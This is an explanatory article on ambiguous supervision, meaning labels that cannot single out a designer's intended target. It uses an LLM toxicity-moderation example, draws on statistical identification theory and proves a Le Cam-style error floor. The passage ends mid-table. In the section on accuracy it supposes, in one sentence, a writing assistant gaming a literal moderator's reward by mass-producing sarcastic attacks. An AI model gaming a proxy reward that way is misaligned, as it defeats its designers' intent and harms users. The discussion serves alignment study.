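# Ambiguous Supervision: Limits on Learning a Target That the Feedback Cannot Single Out

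## Targets, supervision and competing readings

Ambiguous supervision arises in machine learning when the feedback that trains a system fits more than one version of what its designer wanted. If two versions of a goal would have led to the same labels, ratings or demonstrations, the system cannot learn from that feedback which version the designer had in mind, and collecting more feedback of the same kind does not help. The problem is part of what AI safety researchers call specification, which Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, define as conveying to a machine learning system what its designers would like it to do. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the stand-in that the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves). Ambiguous supervision concerns the step from the ideal to the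 design specification when the designer conveys the goal through examples or ratings.

More and more of those ratings come from large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce and judge text. Research on toxic online conversation, for instance, long relied on Perspective, a Google scoring tool that shuts down at the end of 2026. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, expect language models to make future measurements.

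### A moderator and two readings

The running example comes from *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026), a mathematical treatment of supervision by language models. A designer wants a model that moderates user comments and writes the instruction "label the comment toxic or safe", which does not mention sarcasm. A user posts "That was a brilliant move, genius." Under the literal reading, only comments with an insulting word or phrase are toxic, so this one is safe. Under the broad reading, personal attacks are toxic even when they are sarcastic, so this one is toxic. Either would be a sensible policy. Suppose that the two readings give different answers on 20% of comments (a figure invented for easy arithmetic). Suppose also that the training labels come from a second language model, which receives the same instruction and returns one word per comment.

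Real prompts leave the same gap. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reproduces an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5 has to judge whether the comment "Stop confusing liberals with facts" is toxic, answering only yes or no. The comment is sarcastic but contains no insulting word. The model's reasoning mode was on, but the response contained no reasoning, so a reader could not tell which notion of toxicity lay behind the label. The definition that accompanies Civil Comments, a widely used archive of comments from news sites, describes toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that might discourage people from taking part, which does not settle the question either.

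Other researchers have resolved this ambiguity in different ways. The rating template in *CARE* (2026), also for Civil Comments, includes a guideline to focus on a comment's literal wording. Under a moderation prompt in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), mockery of a politician can be toxic, but mild sarcasm should not be treated as abuse when it does not clearly degrade anyone. This is a third policy, between the literal and the broad one, and all three are described as measuring toxicity.

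In the example, the *target* is the labelling that the designer wants the moderator to learn. It is a function f that assigns a label f(x) to each comment x. A *candidate target*, or reading, is a labelling that the designer might have meant, given everything specified so far. Here there are two, the literal reading f₁ and the broad reading f₂. The *supervision channel* is the process that turns the target into the labels the learner sees. Here it consists of the instruction, the labelling model and any software that extracts a label from the model's answer. The *learner* is any procedure that takes labelled comments and returns a rule h for labelling new ones. It may be arbitrarily sophisticated and may use randomness.

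The *disagreement mass* D is the share of cases on which two candidate targets give different answers:

D = P(f₁(X) ≠ f₂(X)) = 0.2,

where X is a comment drawn at random from the traffic the moderator will face. The *risk* of a rule h is its expected error measured against the target:

R(h) = P(h(X) ≠ f(X)).

Textbooks usually define risk slightly differently. The course notes *Lecture 19*, on statistical learning theory, measure it against the label y that comes with each example in the data. The two definitions agree if the labels are the target's labels. But in the moderation example, a moderator that perfectly copies a broad-reading labeller makes no errors against the labels, yet errs on 20% of comments if the designer meant the literal reading.

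Anahtarci calls a channel *target-blind* when its labels have the same probabilities under every candidate target. The labelling model in the example is target-blind because it receives only the instruction and the comment. Neither contains the designer's unstated intention, so the labels would have been the same if that intention had been different.

The labels alone cannot show that the labelling model understood the instruction as the designer did, because they would be the same if the designer had meant something else. The model may well have understood it that way, and its labels would then reflect the target, but any evidence for this has to come from elsewhere. If the designer briefed the labellers or corrected their early work, the labels depend on what the designer wanted and the channel is no longer blind. Anahtarci assumes that the channel is blind and does not test this. Whether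 a given labelling pipeline is blind depends on how people built it.

### Four sources of error

A moderator that learns from these labels can go wrong for four reasons. The most familiar is too little data. A sample of fifty labelled comments may contain the word "genius" only twice, both times as sincere praise. The resulting loss, which statisticians call estimation error, shrinks as the sample grows.

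The learner's hypothesis class, the set of rules it can express, may also be too small. A moderator that can only look up words in a list might come close to the literal reading, but it cannot express the broad one, because sarcasm depends on how words combine. The error that results from too small a class is called approximation error. *Estimation versus approximation error*, a page from an online textbook, explains that this error can fall to zero once the class is large enough to contain the best rule, but that finding the rule then takes more data. The need for more data is not a problem if data is unlimited.

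Labels can also contain random mistakes. Suppose the labeller knows the right answer but has an independent 10% chance of slipping each time they label a comment. The majority of three labels for the same comment is then wrong about 3% of the time, and the majority of five less than 1%. Pooling many similar comments gives a learner much the same benefit without paying for repeated labels. Random mistakes make learning slower and more expensive, but enough data overcomes them as long as the right label remains the more common one for each comment.

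The ambiguity remains even when all three problems are removed, so that comments are unlimited, the learner can express any rule, and the labeller never makes a mistake. If this labeller happens to follow the broad reading, the learner recovers f₂ exactly. Its risk is then zero if the designer meant f₂ and 20% if the designer meant f₁. More labels don't reduce the 20% because they contain no information about which reading the designer meant. Distrusting the labels and adopting f₁ swaps the two outcomes. Choosing between the readings by a fair coin toss gives an expected error of 10% whichever one the designer meant. This is half of D, and no learner can guarantee a lower expected error.

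Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which Rudner and Toner describe, has the same structure. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired, and the tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The designers wanted it to rate strong candidates highly, but the data supported high ratings for people who resembled earlier hires. Because the hiring record already existed, it would have been the same whichever goal the designers had. Training on more years of records would have taught the tool Amazon's hiring habits in more detail.

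The fourth source of error is easy to mistake for random slips, because labellers who resolve an ambiguity in different ways produce labels that look noisy. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ran an experiment that separates the two. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Members of the first group gave their personal opinions and agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. The second group applied "the criteria for hate speech" with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with detailed guidelines, and agreed 93.7% of the time. Careless slips are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement in the first two groups, since there was so much less of it in the third. Adding a thousand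 labellers to the second group would have measured the split in opinion more precisely without removing it. The high agreement in the third group shows that people could apply the guidelines in the same way, but not that the guidelines captured what their author wanted.

The evidence for models as labellers is similar but messier. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, gave four open models either a concise rubric or the full guideline that human annotators had used. The full guideline brought all four closer to the human ratings of toxicity. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement rose from −0.54 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model had partly been applying the rating scale in reverse, and flipping its scores would have raised agreement to 0.39, so part of the gain had nothing to do with the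 meaning of "toxic". For ratings of bias and personalisation, the full guideline helped some models and hurt others.

Labels can be ambiguous even when raters make no errors. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model raters who may find several answers reasonable but have to pick one. Suppose half of the answers for the "genius" comment are "toxic". Half the raters may accept only "toxic" and half only "safe", or every rater may find both answers defensible and choose at random. The recorded answers are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, without rater error, one can infer from these forced choices which answers raters found reasonable only if the response options cover every combination of answers, for instance through a "maybe" that raters must use when both seem right. In their simulations,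 one rating per item with such options was as useful for choosing an automated judge as three ratings per item without them.

### Accuracy on average and information about the target

A designer who worries about the labels will probably check their accuracy. But accuracy measures how often the labels match one particular target, whereas the learner needs labels that would have come out differently had the target been different. A channel can do well on accuracy and supply nothing of the latter. Anahtarci gives a formula for a labeller that guesses on the disputed comments and errs at rate e on the rest:

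average label error = D/2 + (1 − D)e.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.02, 11.6% of the labels are wrong, so accuracy is just over 88%. If the readings differed on only 2% of comments and e were 0.01, accuracy would be about 98%. That would satisfy most people who audit labels, but the labels would still be right only half the time on the comments where the readings differ.

The table covers four channels for the moderation example. The first three make no mistakes on the undisputed 80% of comments, and the fourth is wrong on a tenth of those comments.

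| Label on the disputed 20% | Accuracy if the designer meant the literal reading | Accuracy if the designer meant the broad reading | Do enough labels settle the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 100% | 80% | No |
| Always "toxic" | 80% | 100% | No |
| Coin toss | 90% | 90% | No |
| The designer's reading, 60% of the time | 84% | 84% | Yes |

The channel that always answers "safe" may be perfectly accurate, but it can't help tell the readings apart because it gives the same answer under both. The last channel could be a group of labellers who half remember a briefing from the designer. Of the channels that are equally accurate under both readings, this one is the least accurate, yet it solves the problem. The labellers mark sarcastic attacks "toxic" 40% of the time if the designer meant the literal reading and 60% if the designer meant the broad one. A learner given the information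 that the labellers favour the designer's reading needs only a few hundred such comments to identify that reading.

Yue and Vance show how much an average can hide in real labels by comparing language models with the majority votes of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the human majority did not call toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity in Haiku's labels rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while in the human labels it falls slightly. Closer overall agreement with the humans did not prevent this error. When both models flagged as many comments as the human raters had, a version of Haiku that scored comments from 0 to 100 agreed with the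 humans more closely than Google's Gemma did, but it got the direction of the trend wrong, while Gemma got it right.

Haiku's bias is a milder problem than a target-blind channel because human labels can expose it. In the moderation example, there is nothing comparable to check against until someone asks the designer about sarcasm.

If D is small, the possible loss is small too, provided that the moderator keeps seeing the same mix of comments. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, gives a reason to doubt that the mix will stay the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual situation in training, where the true objective is unobserved and the system optimises a proxy that developers build from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. After target-blind supervision, several objectives may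 match every label collected, and the proxy may be the wrong one. If a writing assistant earns its reward from a moderator that reads comments literally, it could produce sarcastic attacks in such numbers that comments of this kind rise from a fifth of what the moderator sees to nearly all of it.

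## Identifiability in statistics

In statistical terms, the moderator's labels do not identify the designer's reading. A *parameter* is an unknown quantity in a description of how data arise, such as the share of voters who favour a candidate. It is *identifiable* if different values always give the data different probabilities. If P_θ stands for the probability distribution of the data when the parameter has the value θ, the condition is:

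if θ ≠ θ′, then P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

A coin's chance of landing heads is identifiable from a record of tosses, because coins with different chances land heads at different rates in the long run. The chances may not be identifiable if someone tosses two coins out of sight and reports only whether both landed heads. A pair with chances of 90% and 40% will both land heads 36% of the time, and so will a pair with chances of 60% each, so we can't tell which pair was tossed from any number of reports.

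### Supply and demand

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to estimate demand curves from market data. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) name Wright and Working, who wrote between 1915 and 1928, as the first economists to raise it. Koopmans (1949) gave the classic exposition in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*.

A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers would offer. Market records contain only one price and one quantity per period, the point where the two curves crossed. Both curves also shift between periods for reasons that nobody recorded. With invented numbers, a market might follow these equations:

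demand: q = 15 − 3p + u
supply: q = 3 + 3p + v

Here q is quantity, p is price, and u and v are random shifts that average zero. The average price is 2 and the average quantity is 9.

Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. He adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and passes the result off as demand. For his false supply equation he uses two fifths of demand and three fifths of supply:

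false demand: q = 11 − p + (2u + v)/3
false supply: q = 7.8 + 0.6p + (2u + 3v)/5

Every price and quantity that fits the true demand and supply curves also fits the false ones, so more records would not reveal which pair is true. The false pair is also consistent with economic theory, since its demand curve slopes down and its supply curve slopes up. But when the price rises by 1, buyers take 3 fewer units according to the true demand curve and 1 fewer according to the false one.

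If the product is a crop, weather can help identify the demand curve. Suppose that sellers offer 6 more units at any given price in wet seasons than in dry ones, and that rain has no effect on what buyers want. In wet seasons the average price is then 1 instead of 2, and the average quantity is 12 instead of 9. Rain shifts the supply curve while the demand curve stays fixed, so the difference between the seasons' averages gives the true slope of demand, −3. The false demand equation predicts a quantity of 10 at the lower price. It could fit the data only if rainfall were added to it, which the assumption about buyers rules out. The supply curve is still not identifiable, because a false supply equation may contain rainfall. Identifying it would require something that shifts only demand, such as consumers' income.

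The slope of −3 is correct only if rain does not affect buyers. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, point out that the data cannot test assumptions that are just sufficient to identify an equation. They also warn researchers against adopting an assumption in order to identify the quantity they care about.

Someone who only wants to forecast next season's price does not need the true curves as long as conditions stay the same, because both pairs of equations give the same forecasts. Koopmans explains that the difference matters when conditions change, for instance when a government wants to know what a new tax would do. Similarly, the moderator's training labels are enough to predict the same labeller's next label, but not the label the designer would want.

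### Identification and estimation

Koopmans separates the two kinds of uncertainty by supposing that the observer already knows the exact probability distribution of the data, which no finite sample could provide. Any remaining uncertainty is a problem of identification, while the additional uncertainty from having only a finite sample is a problem of estimation. In the hidden coins example, the 36% figure would have a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points with a thousand reports and about 0.15 points with a hundred thousand, but neither sample would help to decide between the two pairs of coins.

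Koopmans and Reiersol define identifiability in general terms. They use *structure* for a complete account of how the data arise and *model* for the set of structures that the researcher considers possible. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they give the observed data the same distribution, and a structure is identifiable if the model contains no other structure equivalent to it. Identifiability therefore depends on what the researcher rules out beforehand as well as on the data. In factor analysis, one of their examples, psychologists explain scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities, and different sets of abilities can account for the same scores.

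### Partial identification

Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that researchers treated identification as all or nothing for most of the twentieth century. If the data did not fix a quantity, they added assumptions until it was fixed. Since the late 1980s, Manski, an economist, has developed the alternative of working out the range of values that the data leave open. A quantity is *partially identified* when the data and assumptions exclude some of its possible values but leave more than one. The remaining values make up the *identified set*.

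Suppose that 80% of people answer a survey and 60% of them say yes. Write γ for the unknown share of the other 20% who would have said yes. The true share in the whole population is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2γ = 0.48 + 0.2γ.

Since γ can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between 0.48 and 0.68. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, shows that, in general, the width of the interval equals the share of people whose answers are missing. A larger survey does not narrow the interval, because it also reaches more people who do not answer. The interval can be wide even for official surveys. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that 67.1% of households responded to the US government's Current Population Survey in July 2025. At that rate, the interval for a yes-or-no question would be about 0.33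 wide, even if every responding household answered it.

If the survey team has to publish a single number, the midpoint, 0.58, can be wrong by at most 0.10, which is half the width of the interval. Every other number risks a larger error. The usual choice would be 0.60, the share among respondents, which is off by 0.12 if everyone who did not answer would have said no. (The next section proves a half-width result for learners in general.) Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, add sampling error to the calculation. With N respondents, the largest possible mean squared error of the midpoint (the square of its error, averaged over repeated samples) is

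¼ × (0.8²/N + 0.2²).

The square root of this is about 0.108 with 100 respondents, 0.101 with 1,000 and 0.100 with a million. Only the first term shrinks as the survey grows.

They apply the method to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 took part. Of those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, and the published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points. With no assumption about the people who did not respond, his true share could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

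An interval that wide is useless for forecasting an election. The statistician William Cochran proposed a similar worst-case calculation with two colleagues in 1954, but later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski treats the interval as a starting point because it shows what can be concluded from the data alone, and so how much of any sharper conclusion comes from assumptions.

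| Assumption about those who did not answer | Possible share of yes among them | Possible share of yes overall | Largest error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Within 30 points of respondents | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Within 10 points of respondents | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Same as respondents | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Because the data are the same in every row, all the extra precision comes from the assumption, and the errors in the last column hold only if the assumption is true. Pollsters normally rely on a version of the last row, applied within groups of similar people. Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, since stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

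Data can refute some assumptions but not others. No survey result could contradict an assumption that concerns only the people who did not answer, but a result can contradict an assumption about the whole population. For example, this survey would refute the assumption that fewer than 45% of all people would say yes, because 48% of everyone sampled said yes.

An assumption that links several sources of data can narrow the range of possible values, and the data can sometimes refute it. In an example from Manski, records from three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Both of these bounds come from the two widest intervals. If the third interval had started at 0.65, it would not have overlapped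 with the second and the assumption would have been false, but an overlap doesn't prove the assumption true.

A different kind of data can narrow the interval without any such assumption. If the survey team went back and got answers from half the people who had not responded, the interval would be half as wide.

### Features that the data do identify

Some features of a target can be identifiable even when the whole target is not. Koopmans defines a feature as identifiable if it has the same value in every structure that is observationally equivalent to the true one. In the example of the two hidden coins, the product of their chances of heads is identifiable, although the separate chances are not.

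The survey's interval of 0.48 to 0.68 does not show whether a majority would say yes. If 70% of respondents had said yes, the interval would have been 0.56 to 0.76. The exact share would still be unknown, but it would certainly be more than half, and many decisions depend only on that.

Koopmans gives an example in which demand depends on price and on buyers' income this year and last year, while supply depends only on price. Suppose an extra unit of this year's income raises demand by 4, and an extra unit of last year's raises it by 2. Mixing the equations, with a weight of two thirds on demand and one third on supply, changes these effects to 8/3 and 4/3. This year's income still has twice the effect of last year's, so the data identify the ratio, even though they don't identify how demand responds to price.

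An identifiable feature may not be the one somebody needs. Economists often estimate a treatment's effect only on people whose treatment would change with an outside influence, such as a lottery, because they find the assumptions needed to identify that effect plausible. Angrist and Pischke call this style of work a "credibility revolution". Manski objects that it replaces the quantity relevant to policy with one that is easier to identify. A designer would make the same substitution by testing the moderator only on comments where both readings agree.

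### Weak identification

Identification can also succeed in principle but be of little use in practice, a problem called *weak identification*. If rain increased supply by 0.06 units instead of 6, the demand curve would still be identifiable, but the average price in wet seasons would be only 0.01 lower. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so measuring a difference a hundred times smaller with the same relative precision takes ten thousand times as many seasons. If rain had no effect on supply, identification would fail even with infinitely many seasons.

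The same applies to the labellers who half remember a briefing. When they followed the designer's reading 60% of the time, a few hundred disputed comments were enough. At 51%, the margin over an even split is a tenth as large, so it takes about a hundred times as many comments, and at 50% no number of comments is enough.

*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) links identification to the information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the data respond to small changes in the parameters. Under mild conditions, a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, meaning that every small change in the parameters changes the probabilities of the data. When the matrix is close to singular, identification is weak. The test covers only nearby values. If measurements scatter around the square of a parameter, the values 2 and −2 are observationally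 equivalent, although enough data would distinguish 2 from any value close to it. Similarly, two readings of an instruction can be far apart and still fit the same feedback.

In a finite sample, weak and failed identification may look alike, since both leave a wide range of plausible values. Sometimes the data can distinguish between them. For example, an economist can check whether rain affects supply by comparing prices in wet and dry seasons. There is no similar check for the moderation labels. If 60% of sarcastic attacks are labelled "toxic", the labellers may be leaning towards the designer's reading, or they may have a habit unrelated to the designer.

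### A dictionary between the fields

Anahtarci describes learning from a target-blind channel as an identification problem, and most of the vocabulary carries over directly.

| Statistics | Ambiguous supervision | Moderation example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter or structure | Target | The labelling the designer wants |
| Model | Candidate targets, plus assumptions about the channel | The literal and broad readings, labelled by a model that sees only the instruction and the comment |
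| Distribution of the data | What unlimited output from the channel would reveal | How often each comment receives each label |
| Observationally equivalent structures | Competing readings that the channel cannot separate | The literal and broad readings |
| Identified set | Remaining readings | Both readings |
| Identified feature | An answer that all remaining readings share | The labels on the undisputed 80% |

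With a target-blind channel, the identified set contains every candidate the designer started with, because the labels exclude none of them. Partial identification requires a channel whose labels depend on some part of the target. Suppose a third candidate matches the literal reading except that it also counts swearing at nobody in particular as toxic. If the designer tells the labellers that such swearing is safe but never mentions sarcasm, a learner who knows that the briefing covered swearing can rule out the third candidate with enough labels, but the literal and broad readings will both remain.

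The comparison is imperfect because an economist can assume that the demand curve had a definite slope when the market produced its records, while a designer who has never thought about sarcasm may have no settled view for data to reveal. Asking the designer about sarcasm might lead them to form a view.

The same terms apply when the unknown is a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that try to infer people's preferences from their choices. In both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

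## The error floor and its proof

In the moderation example, no learner can guarantee an expected error below 10%, which is half the disagreement mass D. The proof takes four steps and assumes nothing about how the learner works. It is the simplest case of Lucien Le Cam's two-point method, which shows that a problem is hard by finding two possible truths whose data are nearly or completely indistinguishable.

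### The proof for two targets

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are the candidate targets and the channel is target-blind. The learner receives m labelled cases and returns a rule h. Let R₁(h) be the risk of h if the designer meant f₁, and R₂(h) its risk if the designer meant f₂.

Start with a single case x. Let e₁(x) be 1 if h is wrong about x according to f₁, and 0 if it is right. Define e₂(x) in the same way for f₂, and let d(x) be 1 if the two targets differ on x and 0 if they agree. Where the targets differ, h(x) can match at most one of them, so at least one of the two errors is 1. Where they agree, d(x) is 0 and there is nothing to prove. In both cases,

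e₁(x) + e₂(x) ≥ d(x).

Now average over all cases. The averages of e₁ and e₂ are the two risks, and the average of d is the disagreement mass:

R₁(h) + R₂(h) ≥ D.

This is true of every rule. For example, a moderator that errs on 3% of comments under the literal reading must err on at least 17% under the broad one.

The third step brings in the data. Which rule the learner returns depends on chance, through the sample and through any random choices the learner makes. Since the channel is target-blind, the sample has the same probabilities whichever target the designer meant. The learner follows the same procedure in both cases, so it also returns each possible rule with the same probability. Averaging the inequality over this one distribution of rules gives

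E R₁(h) + E R₂(h) ≥ D,

where E stands for the expected value. Finally, two numbers that add up to at least D cannot both be smaller than D/2:

max{E R₁(h), E R₂(h)} ≥ D/2.

The proof uses blindness only in the third step. If the labels depended on the target, the learner could return one rule when the designer meant f₁ and another when the designer meant f₂. The second inequality would still hold for each rule separately, but it would not rule out zero risk in both cases.

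The result holds for any sample size m and any amount of computing power, even if the learner knows both targets and exactly how the channel works. It also holds if the learner chooses which comments to have labelled. The label of its first choice has the same probabilities under both targets, so its second choice does too, and so on through the whole sample.

The same argument applies to the survey example in the previous section. The distances from any published number to the two ends of the interval add up to at least the interval's width, so at least one of those distances is half the width or more.

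A coin toss between the two targets achieves this bound, so no better bound is possible for two targets. One toss for the whole moderator gives an actual error of either zero or 20%, while a separate toss for each disputed comment keeps the error close to 10%. The learner can also avoid randomness by following the literal reading on half of the disputed comments and the broad reading on the rest. That moderator is optimal in the worst case, but few designers would want it, because it arbitrarily punishes some sarcastic attacks and allows others.

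### More than two admissible answers

A case may have more than two defensible answers. Anahtarci calculates the floor for this situation exactly. Let k(x) be the number of admissible answers for case x, and suppose that the designer might have meant any labelling that gives every case one of its admissible answers. With a target-blind channel, the smallest worst-case risk that any learner can guarantee is

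V = the average over cases of 1 − 1/k(x).

A learner achieves V by picking uniformly at random from the admissible answers in each case. Whichever answer the designer meant, this guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k(x).

To show that no learner does better, Anahtarci chooses the target at random from a list of labellings. The admissible answers for each case are numbered, and the labellings cycle through these numbers. If some cases have two answers and others have three, six labellings are enough, since six is a multiple of both. The first labelling gives answer 1 everywhere, the second gives answer 2 everywhere, and the third gives answer 1 where there are two answers and answer 3 where there are three. Over the six labellings, each answer to a given case appears equally often. Any answer the learner gives to case x is therefore right with probability at most 1/k(x), because the data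 contain no information about which labelling was chosen. The learner's average risk over the list is then at least V, and so is its risk under the worst labelling, which cannot be lower than the average.

Suppose that the moderator has three labels, "safe", "borderline" and "toxic". If 80% of comments have one admissible label, 15% have two and 5% have three, then

V = 0.15 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 2/3 ≈ 10.8%.

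Counting only whether a comment has more than one admissible label would have given a floor of D/2, or 10%. The formula's result is also close to D/2 in real data. Anahtarci applies the formula to ChaosNLI, a collection in which about 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He counts an answer as admissible if at least 20% of people chose it, and gets a floor of 26.3% for one part of the collection and 38.6% for another. D/2 is 26.1% and 37.6% for the same parts. The values are close because all three answers were admissible for only 1.3% and 5.9% of the items.

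The formula assumes that the designer could have meant any combination of admissible answers, including a literal reading of one sarcastic comment and a broad reading of the next. Real readings are usually more consistent, which can lower the floor. For example, an instruction with yes-or-no labels might have three readings, each of which differs from the other two on a separate 10% of comments. Two labels are then admissible on 30% of comments, so V is 15%. But if the designer must have meant one of the three readings throughout, a moderator that always gives the majority answer errs on 10% of comments, whichever reading the designer meant. No learner can guarantee a lower error, because any two readings differ on 20% of comments, which gives a two-target floor of 10%.

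### Channels that leak some information

Most channels only partly distinguish the two targets, so the bound needs a measure of how different the data look under each. The usual measure is *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no sample could come from both.

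TV measures how well someone can guess which of two distributions a sample came from. The guesser can mistake the first for the second or the second for the first, and the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities is exactly 1 − TV. *About the lower bounds for the multiple testing problem* (2018) traces this result to work by Le Cam from 1973.

With a leaky channel, the learner may return different rules under the two targets, so the third step of the proof no longer covers all samples. It still covers the part that the two distributions have in common, whose total probability is 1 − TV. Hence

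max{E R₁(h), E R₂(h)} ≥ (D/2)(1 − TV),

where TV compares the entire samples of m labelled cases. A blind channel has a TV of 0, which brings back the bound of D/2.

The general version of Le Cam's lemma in *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) would give only half this error floor, or 5% for a blind channel in the moderation example. The lemma first converts the learner's answer into a guess between two truths, and a wrong guess guarantees only that the answer is at least half the distance between them away from the correct one. For classification errors, adding the two risks directly avoids losing this factor of two.

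The labellers who half remember a briefing and follow the designer's reading 60% of the time are an example of a leaky channel. A learner that has this information can take a majority vote over the disputed comments.

| Labels on disputed comments | TV | Lowest error a learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 8.0% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 4.9% |
| 25 | 0.69 | 3.1% |
| 101 | 0.96 | 0.4% |

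The last column is exact because the channel is symmetric between the two readings. Anahtarci shows that, in general, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is between (D/2)(1 − TV) and twice that amount.

With a weaker briefing, the TV of the whole sample still approaches 1 as independent labels accumulate, only more slowly.

Other extensions of the method compare more than two targets. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) unifies several kinds of lower bound and covers learners that choose their own data. It treats the two-point argument as the simplest form of Le Cam's convex hull method, which compares a mixture of several targets with a mixture of several others. This can reveal a difficulty that no single pair shows, because two mixtures may be hard to tell apart even when each target in one is easy to tell from each target in the other.

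### Worst case and average

The 10% floor applies to the error under the worse of the two readings. A moderator that always follows the literal reading makes no errors if the designer meant that reading. This could happen by luck, or because the learner had a good default, for instance from seeing many similar instructions and learning what people usually mean by them. The theorem limits what can be guaranteed without knowing the designer's actual target. As Anahtarci notes, it puts no lower limit on the risk at that target.

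A prior changes the calculation. Suppose that the designer meant the literal reading with probability p and the broad reading with probability 1 − p, and that the labels come from a blind channel. On a disputed comment, the literal answer is wrong with probability 1 − p and the broad answer with probability p. The best policy is to give the more probable answer every time, which results in an average error of

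min(p, 1 − p) × D.

We can picture p as a share of designers. Of the many designers who write "label the comment toxic or safe", 90% might mean the literal reading.

| Moderator's policy | Error for literal designers | Error for broad designers | Average over all designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always literal | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Literal with probability 75% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Coin toss | 10% | 10% | 10% |
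| Always broad | 20% | 0% | 18% |

The literal default has by far the lowest average error, but the one designer in ten who meant the broad reading gets a moderator that is wrong on a fifth of comments. The coin toss lowers that designer's error rate but raises everyone else's. Which policy is better depends on whether the 90% figure is reliable and on how bad the errors are for the minority. If a missed attack did ten times as much harm as a wrongly flagged joke, the literal default would cause an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2 units of harm per comment, compared with 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18 for the broad default.

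When p = 1/2 (even odds), the average error is 10% for all four policies in the table, and no other policy does better. A policy's worst-case error is never lower than its average error, so this is another proof that the floor is at least 10%. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives Le Cam's inequality in the same way, from a lower bound on average risk under an even prior. Statisticians call such a prior *least favourable* because it makes the lowest achievable average error as large as possible.

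### A permanent floor and slow learning

Some published limits on learning from feedback look like error floors but shrink as data accumulate. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. His proof uses two possible worlds. In most contexts the two worlds are alike. In a "hard" share α of contexts, there are two actions, A and B. A is better in one world and B is better in the other, and the labels there differ from an even split by only ε. If γ is the value at stake between the two worlds, then after n queries any learner's expected loss in one of the worlds is at least

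(γ/4) × exp(−nακ(ε)).

The function κ(ε) measures how much evidence a single label from a hard context provides. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average strength of the evidence for one distribution over another, between a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε and one that lands heads with probability ½ − ε:

κ(ε) = 2ε × ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)) ≈ 8ε².

The bound comes from applying Le Cam's argument to a leaky channel. If a learner's losses in the two worlds always sum to at least γ, the larger loss is at least (γ/2)(1 − TV). By a standard inequality, 1 − TV is at least half of exp(−KL). Only queries that reach hard contexts, a share α of the total, provide any evidence, so the KL for the whole sample is nακ(ε).

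With α = ε = 0.05, κ is about 0.02 and ακ about 0.001. The bound therefore starts at γ/4 and falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, with every 1,000 queries, reaching about 0.00001γ after 10,000. Because the bound falls exponentially, each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more queries. The theorem doesn't show that a learner needs exponentially many samples to tell the two worlds apart, which is what Gaikwad writes in the abstract.

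The definition of the feedback channel does not fit this result. Under that definition, labels in hard contexts favour the truly better action with probability ½ + wε, where w is +1 in one world and −1 in the other, but the better action also changes between the worlds. The table shows the consequence for ε = 0.05.

| World | Better action | Labels favour A if ½ + wε refers to the better action | Labels favour A if ½ + wε refers to A |
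|---|---|---|---|
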